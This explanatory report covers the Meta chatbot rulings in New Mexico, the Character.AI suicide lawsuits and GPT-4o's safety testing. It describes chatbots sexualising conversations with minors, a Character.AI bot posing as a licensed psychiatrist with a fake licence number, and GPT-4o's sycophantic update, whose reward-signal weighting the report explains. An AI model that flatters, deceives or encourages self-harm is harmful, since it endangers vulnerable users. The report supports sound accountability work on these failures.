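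Axios later corrected the headline, but NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a notice from the university's engineering school, kept the first version. It also said that the chatbots had broken the rules "up to 67% of the time". The phrase "of the time" makes a result from hostile testing sound like a measure of everyday use. The headline's reference to "kids" was also too broad, because only one of the three test categories was specifically about children.

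### What the jury decided

The jury began deliberating on 23 March 2026, after a six-week trial, and reached a verdict the next day. It found that Meta had willfully misled users about the safety of its products and had engaged in an unconscionable trade practice, according to TechYes' *Meta new mexico jury verdict* (2026). Jurors counted 37,500 violations under each claim, and the $375 million penalty was based on the total of 75,000. The state had asked for close to $2 billion.

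The jurors were instructed to count people under 18 in New Mexico who had used "the platform" because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They were not counting false statements or harmful conversations. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes the instruction. An expert for the state testified that Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024. The jury's figure for each claim is about a fifth of that number.

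This method of counting did not separate harm caused by chatbots from harm caused by anything else on Facebook or Instagram. Jurors also don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can say exactly how much McCoy's chatbot figures influenced them. But most of what is known about the trial suggests the influence was small.

The state had built its case around an undercover operation. Investigators set up accounts that appeared to belong to children, including a profile of a 13-year-old girl, and suspected predators sent them large numbers of messages. McCoy's research centre linked the penalty to this operation in its account of the verdict, *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (NYU Center for Cybersecurity, 2026), which did not mention chatbots. Hughes (2026) reported in *Expert stresses Meta products' addictive nature in New Mexico trial* that McCoy had also used internal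 documents to show the jury that Meta knew of some harms from its products' addictive features.

Jurors watched a recorded deposition of Zuckerberg on 4 March that explored what the designers of Facebook and Instagram had known, according to Lee (2026) in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*. In closing arguments, the state's lawyer Linda Singer said that young people were spending too much time on Meta's products and had "lost control", Fortune (2026) reported. "Meta knew that and it didn't disclose it," she told the jury.

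The New Mexico Department of Justice's briefing on the case, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), lists deceptive safety claims, harmful recommendation algorithms, weak age checks and addictive design, but doesn't mention chatbots. The verdict therefore shows that the jury thought Meta had misled young people in New Mexico about the risks of its platforms, but it doesn't establish that Meta's chatbots harmed anyone or that the company lied about them.

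### The judge's order on chatbots

A second phase, without a jury, ran from 4 to 22 May 2026. Judge Bryan Biedscheid had to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, and what Meta should do about it. On 6 August he ruled against the company. He compared Facebook and Instagram to a factory, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children to the pollution it produces.

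Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. The state had proposed a 15-year plan, but he limited it to five years and reduced the sum further because other social media companies shared responsibility for the harm. With the jury's penalty, the total came to $942 million.

Biedscheid's 68-page judgment contains only one finding about chatbots, that users' harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extended to sexualised interactions with its chatbots. He based it on testimony that Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, gave on 7 May, more than six weeks after the jury's verdict. The judgment does not cite the emails from Sinha, Davis and Clegg or the red-teaming report, and it cites McCoy only on features such as autoplay and notifications.

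Biedscheid nevertheless sharply criticised Meta's defence. The company had spent much of the case showing how often teenagers got around its age checks and other safety tools, yet it "expressed exasperated surprise", he wrote, that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He concluded that Meta should have expected teenagers and others to use them mischievously or maliciously. This reasoning would make it hard for any chatbot company to blame a harmful conversation on a user who broke its rules.

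He ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot in a way that "simulates or discusses" such an interaction with a minor. The restriction on adults covers the romances with underage characters that Sinha and Davis had wanted to block in January 2024.

Meta's 2025 guidelines for contractors already prohibited much of this. The order adds enforcement, because the state can return to court and ask for penalties if Meta fails to comply. Torrez counted the chatbot limits among the most important parts of the ruling, according to Newsday's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

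However, the order's wording could cause trouble. Read literally, the ban on an adult using a chatbot to discuss a sexualised interaction with a minor could cover a survivor describing childhood abuse, or a parent asking how to recognise grooming. The word "prevent" also sets a standard that no chatbot company is likely to meet every time. The judgment excludes WhatsApp, where Meta also offers its assistant, from its orders, but the chatbot passage doesn't name any app, so the two sides may dispute whether it covers conversations there.

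Enforcement will depend partly on Meta's own reports. Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent child-safety monitor, calling the proposal vague. Instead, Meta must file a public progress report with the court every six months. Meta must also work out which users are minors. If it believes a user is under 18 but cannot estimate a precise age, it must treat them as a minor until they prove otherwise.

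The emails, test results and $942 million all belong to New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta, which is easy to confuse with two other legal matters. Later in August 2026, Torrez criticised a separate $18 billion settlement by Meta for omitting protections that New Mexico had won at trial (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). His office also has another case against Meta, over data privacy and civic harms, and expected its trial to begin in September (Gioino, 2026, *New Mexico’s attorney general reportedly pushes new social media safety laws*).

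Meta said it would appeal the August ruling. The new safeguards would apply only in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing them, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). If the company posts a bond, the five-year term will pause until the appeals end.

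## What did the Character.AI lawsuits bring out before they were settled?

Families suing Character.AI obtained hundreds of documents and sworn testimony from both founders, but the public has seen very little of either. The leading case, Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son, ended in a settlement announced in January 2026, about four months before the discovery deadline. Its main public result was a May 2025 ruling that treated a chatbot app as a product and kept Google in the case. State governments have since filed their own suits.

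### The death of Sewell Setzer

Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Tech Justice Law, which represents Sewell's parents, describes the case as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company in its summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Both founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and they returned there in August 2024.

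Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the family's account in her *Order* (2025). Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He became withdrawn and quit a school basketball team. A therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media for his problems.

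In February 2024 Sewell's parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and promised a chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen that he would come home to her. He asked what she would say if he could come home right now. The chatbot replied, "please do my sweet king", and he died soon afterwards.

The messages are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but their meaning is open to argument. On its own, the last reply continues a romantic story. The family's lawyers say the app should not have told that story to a boy who had already written about suicide, and that it repeatedly steered him back to the subject instead of triggering any meaningful safeguard.

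### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the suit. On 21 May 2025, she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway made no findings about what Character.AI or Google had done.

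The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, which limits the power of US courts to punish speech. Because a chatbot has no constitutional rights, Character Technologies argued that the company's users had a right to receive the characters' output. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court once allowed a beer vendor to challenge a law on behalf of the young men the vendor could not serve. But the company still had to show that the output was speech.

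Character.AI's lawyers compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Conway wrote that the Supreme Court protects games because they communicate ideas through such things as dialogue and plot. She said the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the system that generates a chatbot's text.

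She also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions about content to an AI tool. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that Character.AI's output was speech "at this stage".

The judge left open whether chatbot output has the human intent that speech requires, but both supporters and reporters have read more into her ruling than she wrote. Tech Justice Law says she concluded that the output lacks that intent. An Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center made the opposite error, stating that she had found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech", when she had called that right "purported".

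The free-speech group FIRE said in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the ruling rested on "only a cursory analysis". In EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier* (2025), two digital-rights groups asked Conway to allow an immediate appeal.

The critics have a reasonable case. People write each custom character's name and description, and engineers choose how to train the model, so human choices shape the text even though nobody picks the words. But no author had read or approved any of the messages Sewell received, which makes a chatbot quite different from a novel. The settlement left this argument unresolved.

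### Why the app counted as a product

Under Florida law, strict product liability makes a company responsible for a defective product even if the company was not careless. Character Technologies argued that it provided a service, not a product. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, so a family usually cannot sue a game's publisher over a killing that the game's story inspired.

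Conway looked to a Florida case in which a plaintiff blamed the design of Lyft's ride-hailing app for distracting a driver, who then hit the plaintiff. The court there had treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design and not the ideas in it. Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. The parents could bring product claims over the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content, but not over the ideas the characters expressed.

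This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a ride-hailing app. Character.AI's characters wrote "uhm" and stuttered to show nerves, which is both a design choice and part of the text. A jury might have struggled to decide how much of Sewell's distress came from the design and how much from the words. But the ruling helped the parents seek internal records because it made the reasons for each design choice relevant. For example, if engineers had considered and rejected age checks, the parents' lawyers could ask for the emails about that decision.

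### Why Google stayed in the case

Google does not own Character.AI. In August 2024 it made a deal, worth $2.7 billion according to the complaint, to license the company's model and rehire its founders. Google spokesman José Castañeda said that user safety was "a top concern" and that Google took a "cautious and responsible approach" to AI products, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024).

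The parents accused Google of supplying a defective component. They alleged that engineers had first built Character.AI's model at Google, and that the app depended on Google's cloud computing. Conway found these allegations sufficient for the claim to proceed. She noted that it would have failed if the founders had merely used technology that Google had already published.

The parents also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Conway based the knowledge element on the allegation that internal reports had revealed dangers in LaMDA, a chatbot model the founders had worked on at Google. She based the help element on Google's cloud services, which the complaint described as tailored to the start-up's needs. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain,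 2025) reported that she rejected Google's argument that it could not be liable for aiding the company.

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, backed Google's request for an immediate appeal. It argued that the ruling conflicted with a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court decided that Twitter had not aided terrorists merely by letting them use its service like anyone else. Conway had found that case different because Twitter's service was open to the general public. NetChoice's worry is fair, since many cloud providers adapt their services to large customers without knowing much about what those customers build.

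Later evidence weakened part of the claim against Google. In a sworn declaration in August 2025, Shazeer said that Character Technologies had bought most of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023. It signed its agreement with Google Cloud in May, after considering another provider. Google's servers therefore weren't necessary to create the app, but Character Technologies had the agreement with Google for most of the time Sewell used the app.

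### What the founders and Google allegedly knew

Garcia's original complaint relied heavily on published research and interviews, and in July 2025 the parents added detail about Google's role and the app's technical design, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). By September they could also cite testimony and documents from discovery. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), a statement to a Senate subcommittee with court filings attached, made much of this material public.

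| What the parents' lawyers alleged | What supports it in public | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shazeer knew that chatbots could make harmful suggestions | A 2022 paper on LaMDA that he co-wrote | Published document |
| He wanted to release a chatbot faster than Google would | Podcast interviews from 2023 | Public interviews |
| Google's researchers had warned about chatbots that imitate people | A paper written in 2020, and a declaration by one of its authors | Published document and sworn statement |
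| Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021 because of its safety policies | The complaint | Allegation |
| The founders started their company to avoid those policies | The timing of their departure, and the interviews | Inference, disputed by Shazeer |
| Engineers first built Character.AI's model at Google | The founders' earlier work there | Inference, disputed by Shazeer |
| Google knew that Character.AI was defective | Warnings about LaMDA, and Google's ties to the start-up | Inference |

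The LaMDA paper named safety as the first challenge in building such a model and called for guardrails against "harmful suggestions". This is strong evidence that Shazeer knew of the safety problem a year later. But the paper concerned chatbots in general, so it doesn't show what he knew about Character.AI's effect on teenagers.

In one interview Shazeer recalled that the founders had wanted to build their product and "launch as fast as we can". In another he complained that a large company would "move too slow". He confirmed in his deposition that he was the speaker in both. The interviews show that he wanted speed, but not that he wanted to escape safety checks in particular, because large companies also move slowly for other reasons, such as budgets and competing products.

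Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google until December 2020, gave a sworn declaration quoting a paper she wrote that year with seven others. The paper warned that systems built to "believably mimic humans" risked "extreme harms". Google asked her to remove her name from it, and then fired her. Gebru believes the paper helped spread awareness of the dangers, but her declaration doesn't establish that either Character.AI founder read it.

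The public filings contain no proof that Google knew Character.AI was defective. A researcher's warning about LaMDA could show that Google understood the risks of such technology, but the parents needed more direct evidence, such as a Google safety review of the app from before the cloud agreement or the 2024 deal.

Garcia's lawyers argued that the negligence claims required showing only that the defendants should have known what their chatbot would do, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

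In leaked messages from September 2024, seen by The Information, interim chief executive Dominic Perella told staff that business had slowed partly because of the back-to-school season. Character.AI's managers evidently knew that school and college terms affected how much people used the app. The messages do not show how many of those users were under 18.

### From the ruling to the founders' testimony

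Conway's ruling led quickly to new evidence. Shazeer and De Freitas had argued that a Florida court had no power over them because they did not live or do business there. The parents replied that the company was the founders' "alter ego", with no real independence. Conway gave the parents 90 days to gather evidence on this point.

The parents' lawyers sent Shazeer their first requests on 28 May 2025, a week after the ruling. By 19 August he had handed over about 430 documents. The lawyers also questioned both founders under oath. On 8 September they filed a brief that cited the depositions, a pitch deck for investors, Shazeer's employment agreement with Google, the licence agreement with Google and spreadsheets of Sewell's chats.

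In the public version of that brief, one sentence is blacked out after the words "The platform lacked". Others break off where Shazeer describes Google's reasons for caution, where he concedes something about his product, and where the lawyers state how much money he made from the Google deal. The page references to the depositions remain, so readers can tell that testimony on these subjects exists but not what it was.

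The lawyers called one of Sewell's last messages their most significant evidence that the chatbot had contributed to his death. That message is also blacked out. Garcia told the senators that she had not been allowed to read her son's final words because Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets.

Shazeer's side is easier to read. He swore that he founded the company to advance generative AI and that its model contained no proprietary Google code or data. His lawyers, citing his declaration, wrote that Google's safety policies had nothing to do with his departure, and that even if he had left to avoid them, this would not make him personally answerable in Florida. The parents' lawyers believed that it would, if he had used the company as a shield while releasing a product he knew was dangerous.

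The two sides also disagreed about how much control Shazeer had over the company. The parents' lawyers described him as majority shareholder and sole director, while he swore that he became a minority shareholder when an investment round closed in March 2023. Both descriptions could be true of different periods, but the later period matters more here because Sewell started using the app in April.

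This first stage of discovery covered only who ran Character Technologies. Documents on that question would not necessarily include the company's safety tests, its engineers' complaints or its research on young users. Discovery on the case as a whole was due to run until 4 May 2026.

### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims", according to Citizen Digital's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The agreement covered Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. ABC 17 News reported that the same defendants settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

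Conway's court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). About a week after the announcement, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families, said in a joint statement that they would keep working together on young people's safety.

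The other families had brought similar claims. In *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), a Texas mother who filed the second such suit, identified only by her initials, told senators about her son's deposition and a fight over whether her case belonged in arbitration, a private process that keeps most evidence out of public court files. Families filed three more complaints in September 2025, and one accused the app's makers of having "walked away a billion dollars richer", according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

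The families had good reasons to settle. A trial would have meant years of appeals over the speech question, and parents and surviving children would have had to testify about the worst months of their lives. But the settlement removed the public's most likely way to see the founders' full testimony. It also meant no jury would decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death, or whether Google had known enough to share the blame.

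### New limits for teenagers, and the state suits

Character.AI changed its product during the lawsuits. Michigan Public reported that by December 2024 the company was describing a separate model for teenagers that reduced their chances of encountering "sensitive or suggestive content". In late 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. Nolan (2026) noted in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the ban came before the settlement. Garcia said the policy had come "too late".

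The ban suggests the company had concluded that a safer model for teenagers was not enough. It doesn't show when the company concluded this, or whether it did so because of its own tests, the lawsuits or pressure from regulators. Internal records could show that, but the families' cases ended within weeks of the change.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, the day after the settlement filing. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the case as the first by a state over harm from a chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants. OpenAI hired Shazeer in June 2026, according to Futurism.

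Pennsylvania and its medical licensing board filed a very different suit on 1 May 2026 over "Emilie", a character created by a user. According to Dechert, a law firm, the suit alleges that Emilie offered to carry out psychiatric assessments, claimed seven years of practice and, when asked, gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. The character had logged more than 45,000 user interactions by mid-April. Levy (2026) reported in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI after its chatbot allegedly told a state investigator* that the person who questioned Emilie was a state investigator.

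Pennsylvania wants a court order to stop companion bots from posing as licensed professionals, according to the state's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Alleging AI Chatbot Unlawfully Presented Itself as Licensed*. This avoids a weakness in Garcia's case. Sewell had also talked to a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed therapist, but Conway noted that the complaint never specifically alleged that he believed it was licensed. Pennsylvania's case does not depend on what a user believed, because it is about whether the chatbot practised medicine without a licence.

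Pennsylvania could build that case from its investigator's own conversation, without seeing any company emails, which makes the suit quicker to bring but less revealing. Public accounts of the Pennsylvania and Kentucky cases have not reported any newly released internal documents. Discovery could still produce some, particularly in Kentucky, where the state accuses the company of preying on children and leading them to harm themselves.

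Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026, according to the company's own notice. Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private lawsuits, but states can usually continue to enforce consumer-protection and licensing laws. They may still win orders against the company, though collecting money from it would be harder. The state cases are now more likely than the families' suits to reveal what Character.AI's staff knew about its young users.

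## Was GPT-4o's safety testing cut short, and did it cover the harms now in court?

OpenAI ran its final tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in one week before launching the model in May 2024. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, and families suing OpenAI blame it for several deaths. But the rushed tests measured dangers such as help with bioweapons and hacking, so spending longer on them would not have revealed how the model treated a suicidal teenager. In April 2025, OpenAI made a mistake much closer to the harms in the lawsuits when it released an update that flattered users and encouraged their worst impulses, although some of its own testers had doubts.

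### One week in spring 2024

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through a new testing procedure to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders, according to three people familiar with the tests. Before the tests began, OpenAI invited employees to a party to celebrate the model. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the launch was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process."

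Staff complained about the one-week schedule, but they expected GPT-4o to pass. Many of them were dismayed that OpenAI seemed to treat the procedure as an afterthought. The Post did not report that the model had failed a test or that anyone had hidden a result.

A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, also spoke anonymously. He confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but he said a week was enough. He had expected this, and in April he and the company's leaders, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the final model was ready. The evaluators cost hundreds of thousands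 of dollars.

The fallback makes the party look less reckless, because OpenAI could have launched a tested version of GPT-4o on the chosen date even if the newest one had failed. But the plan depended on somebody noticing a problem in time. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them.

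OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. Held also said that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and that it would allow more time in future. The preparedness representative said his team came away thinking, "Let's not do it again."

Both sides accept the one-week timeline but disagree about whether it was long enough. The Post quoted no internal documents on this. Messages about why the leaders chose that date, or a record of how long the advisory group spent on the results, would be better evidence than either side's recollections.

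The story also quoted two former employees, but neither described these tests. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on long-term risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had left in February, before the tests took place.

### What the rushed tests measured

The tests were part of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined these as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or "lead to the severe harm or death of many individuals". It had four categories:

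- **Cybersecurity:** helping people break into computer systems, or doing so without human help.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats:** helping people create such weapons.
- **Persuasion:** changing what people believe, or getting them to act on a belief.
- **Model autonomy:** acquiring resources, copying itself or improving itself without human direction.

Under the 2023 framework, testers rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, first without the model's safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or lower. The advisory group made a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could overrule that decision. The framework set no minimum testing time, so a one-week schedule did not break any written rule about length.

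OpenAI's sample tests for persuasion, the category that sounds closest to the harms in court, included long conversations with a digital "friend". That test would have measured whether the friend changed someone's mind about a political issue, so a chatbot could score low on it and still deepen a user's despair.

A suicide doesn't obviously fit the framework's definition of a catastrophe, though a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can harm many people one at a time. The framework let OpenAI add categories as new dangers emerged, so the company could have added emotional dependence. In April 2025, it instead removed the persuasion category. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would address persuasion in other ways, including limits on political campaigning and the Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave. The revised version, OpenAI's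 *Preparedness Framework*, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI published the 2024 results nearly three months after the launch in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's testing and limits. GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school-level hacking challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 trials of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. In three of 12 comparisons, its political articles and chatbots changed people's opinions more than professional human writing did. OpenAI rated the model's risk as borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else.

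These scores help explain why staff expected GPT-4o to pass. They also suggest that the testers did not miss a catastrophic danger by rushing, although hurried testing can miss abilities that a longer test would find.

### Tests for self-harm and emotional reliance

OpenAI also checked GPT-4o for more ordinary harms outside the Preparedness Framework, including self-harm. The system card describes tests for the problems that users and families later complained about, but those tests varied widely in quality.

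| Problem | Testing described in the system card | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for self-harm | Automated scoring of the model's answers | 1.0, the top score |
| Emotional reliance | Observation of testers and internal users | Some used language suggesting a bond with the model |
| Long conversations | Red teaming with several exchanges per conversation | No separate result |
| Flattery and support for delusions | None | None |

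The top score for self-harm doesn't show what OpenAI had tested before the May launch, because it applies to the text model in use when the company prepared the card in summer 2024 and to a new voice version. OpenAI also did not give the number of test prompts. If it rounded the score to two decimal places, as its other scores suggest, up to one answer in 200 could still have been unsafe.

The test also measured only part of the problem. A chatbot that never gives instructions for self-harm can still agree with a user that life is hopeless, or discourage them from telling their parents. A grader checking for instructions might accept both replies.

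More than 100 outside red teamers tried to make GPT-4o misbehave between early March and late June 2024, so some of their work came after the launch. Their subjects included self-harm. The ten people in the first phase tried one prompt at a time, while later groups of 65 held longer conversations. Most of this work focused on the risks of the new voice features. Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, also assessed the model, but only after its text version was public. They looked at its ability to work independently and to scheme against its overseers.

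OpenAI had seen a warning sign of emotional reliance when one user told the model, "This is our last day together." The company wrote that such cases appeared benign, but that it needed to investigate how these effects might develop over longer periods. It also noted that a model that remembers personal details could make users dependent on it.

OpenAI did follow this up in autumn 2024. Its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The researchers had worried about the humanlike voice, but it made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them,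 or unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more.

In 2020, years before GPT-4o, OpenAI studied Replika, a companion app built on its technology, after users became strongly attached to their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Because Krueger spoke under her own name about tests she ran herself, her account is strong evidence that people at OpenAI knew of this kind of danger, though she was testing a much earlier model.

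Long conversations remained the biggest gap in the testing. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long exchanges, a problem that short tests would probably miss.

### What the one-week report can prove about a suicide

Plaintiffs cite the compressed tests as evidence that OpenAI put its launch date ahead of safety. The Post's reporting supports this claim about priorities, because OpenAI's leaders set the date before the final results came in and the company's own testers felt they had too little time.

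It is much weaker evidence about what caused a particular death. Even perfect tests for bioweapons, hacking, political persuasion and autonomy would have given OpenAI almost no information about how the model would respond to a teenager in distress. The plaintiffs would need to show that OpenAI should have run tests on self-harm and dependence over long conversations, and that the results would have led it to delay or change the product.

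Another difficulty is that GPT-4o kept changing. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, each with new training that affected its personality and helpfulness. Someone who used ChatGPT in spring 2025 was talking to a noticeably different model from the one staff had tested a year earlier. Records on the version that person used would be far more useful in court than records from May 2024.

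A jury might still reason that a company that rushed tests it had publicly called essential would be even less careful about risks it had no formal tests for. That suspicion is fair, but it remains unproven without documents showing how OpenAI handled those other risks.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI finished releasing another GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training and more safeguards for honesty. OpenAI published a longer review on 2 May.

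OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank for a company's account of its own failure. OpenAI admitted that the update had encouraged impulsive actions, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions, which could endanger users' mental health. The company also explained how the update got through several rounds of checks.

The trouble began in training. OpenAI scores a model's practice answers with several "reward signals" and trains it to favour answers that score well. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

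Slightly changing the weight of each signal can change which answer wins. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training would then make flattery more common, even though nobody had decided to reward it.

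The update combined several changes, including the new signal, fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past chats. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened the main signal that was keeping sycophancy in check. It did not publish the weights.

The offline tests, which staff run on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees the model, generally looked good. They covered areas such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although sycophancy went against the Model Spec. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

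By then OpenAI was testing how its models answered questions about suicide and health. But the tests that could stop a release mostly concerned malicious users, such as somebody seeking help with a crime, rather than people who weren't trying to misuse the chatbot, such as a lonely person it keeps agreeing with.

OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. The results were positive. But the tests were badly suited to catching the mistake because they judged the update partly by users' approval, and training it partly on much the same evidence had caused the mistake. People who enjoyed being flattered would have improved the update's score in both training and testing.

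The only real warning came from the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style. According to the review, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI's managers then had to weigh good scores against the testers' unease. They released the update because users in the trials had liked it. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote. The admission is good evidence of why they released it, since OpenAI had little reason to invent a mistake. The review did not name the people who made the decision or quote what the testers wrote to them.

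OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, block a release even when the metrics were good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, add tests for sycophancy and announce even small updates. It said that in some cases it would offer a new version to volunteers first.

### What employees said later

For its investigation, the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Four employees said that users in the trials had preferred the April version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. How often users returned had become an important measure for the product team.

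A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH "off" because it praised users too lavishly and pushed too hard to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries concluded that OpenAI had put performance metrics ahead of the team's judgment.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing, or if the testers described the problem on Slack but reported only a vague impression to the people deciding on the launch. The channel's messages would probably settle the question, since they would show whether the testers used the word "sycophancy" before 25 April and whether any senior manager read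 it.

Withdrawing HH also didn't solve the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that its review described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. The Times reported that the company kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

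GG may matter more to the lawsuits than HH. HH was available to everyone for only a few days, so it can explain only harm that happened then or that grew out of conversations from those days. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH. GG was in use for much longer, and the public knows far less about how OpenAI tested it.

Altman and other leaders began receiving strange emails in March from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, or was revealing the secrets of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that this put the new behaviour "on our radar". Senior people therefore had some warning before HH, but the emails don't prove that they understood the danger to users' mental health.

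OpenAI had no good way to find out how common such conversations were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. In July 2024, soon after the Post's story, five US senators had asked OpenAI how large a safety problem had to become before its monitoring would be highly likely to detect it, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024).

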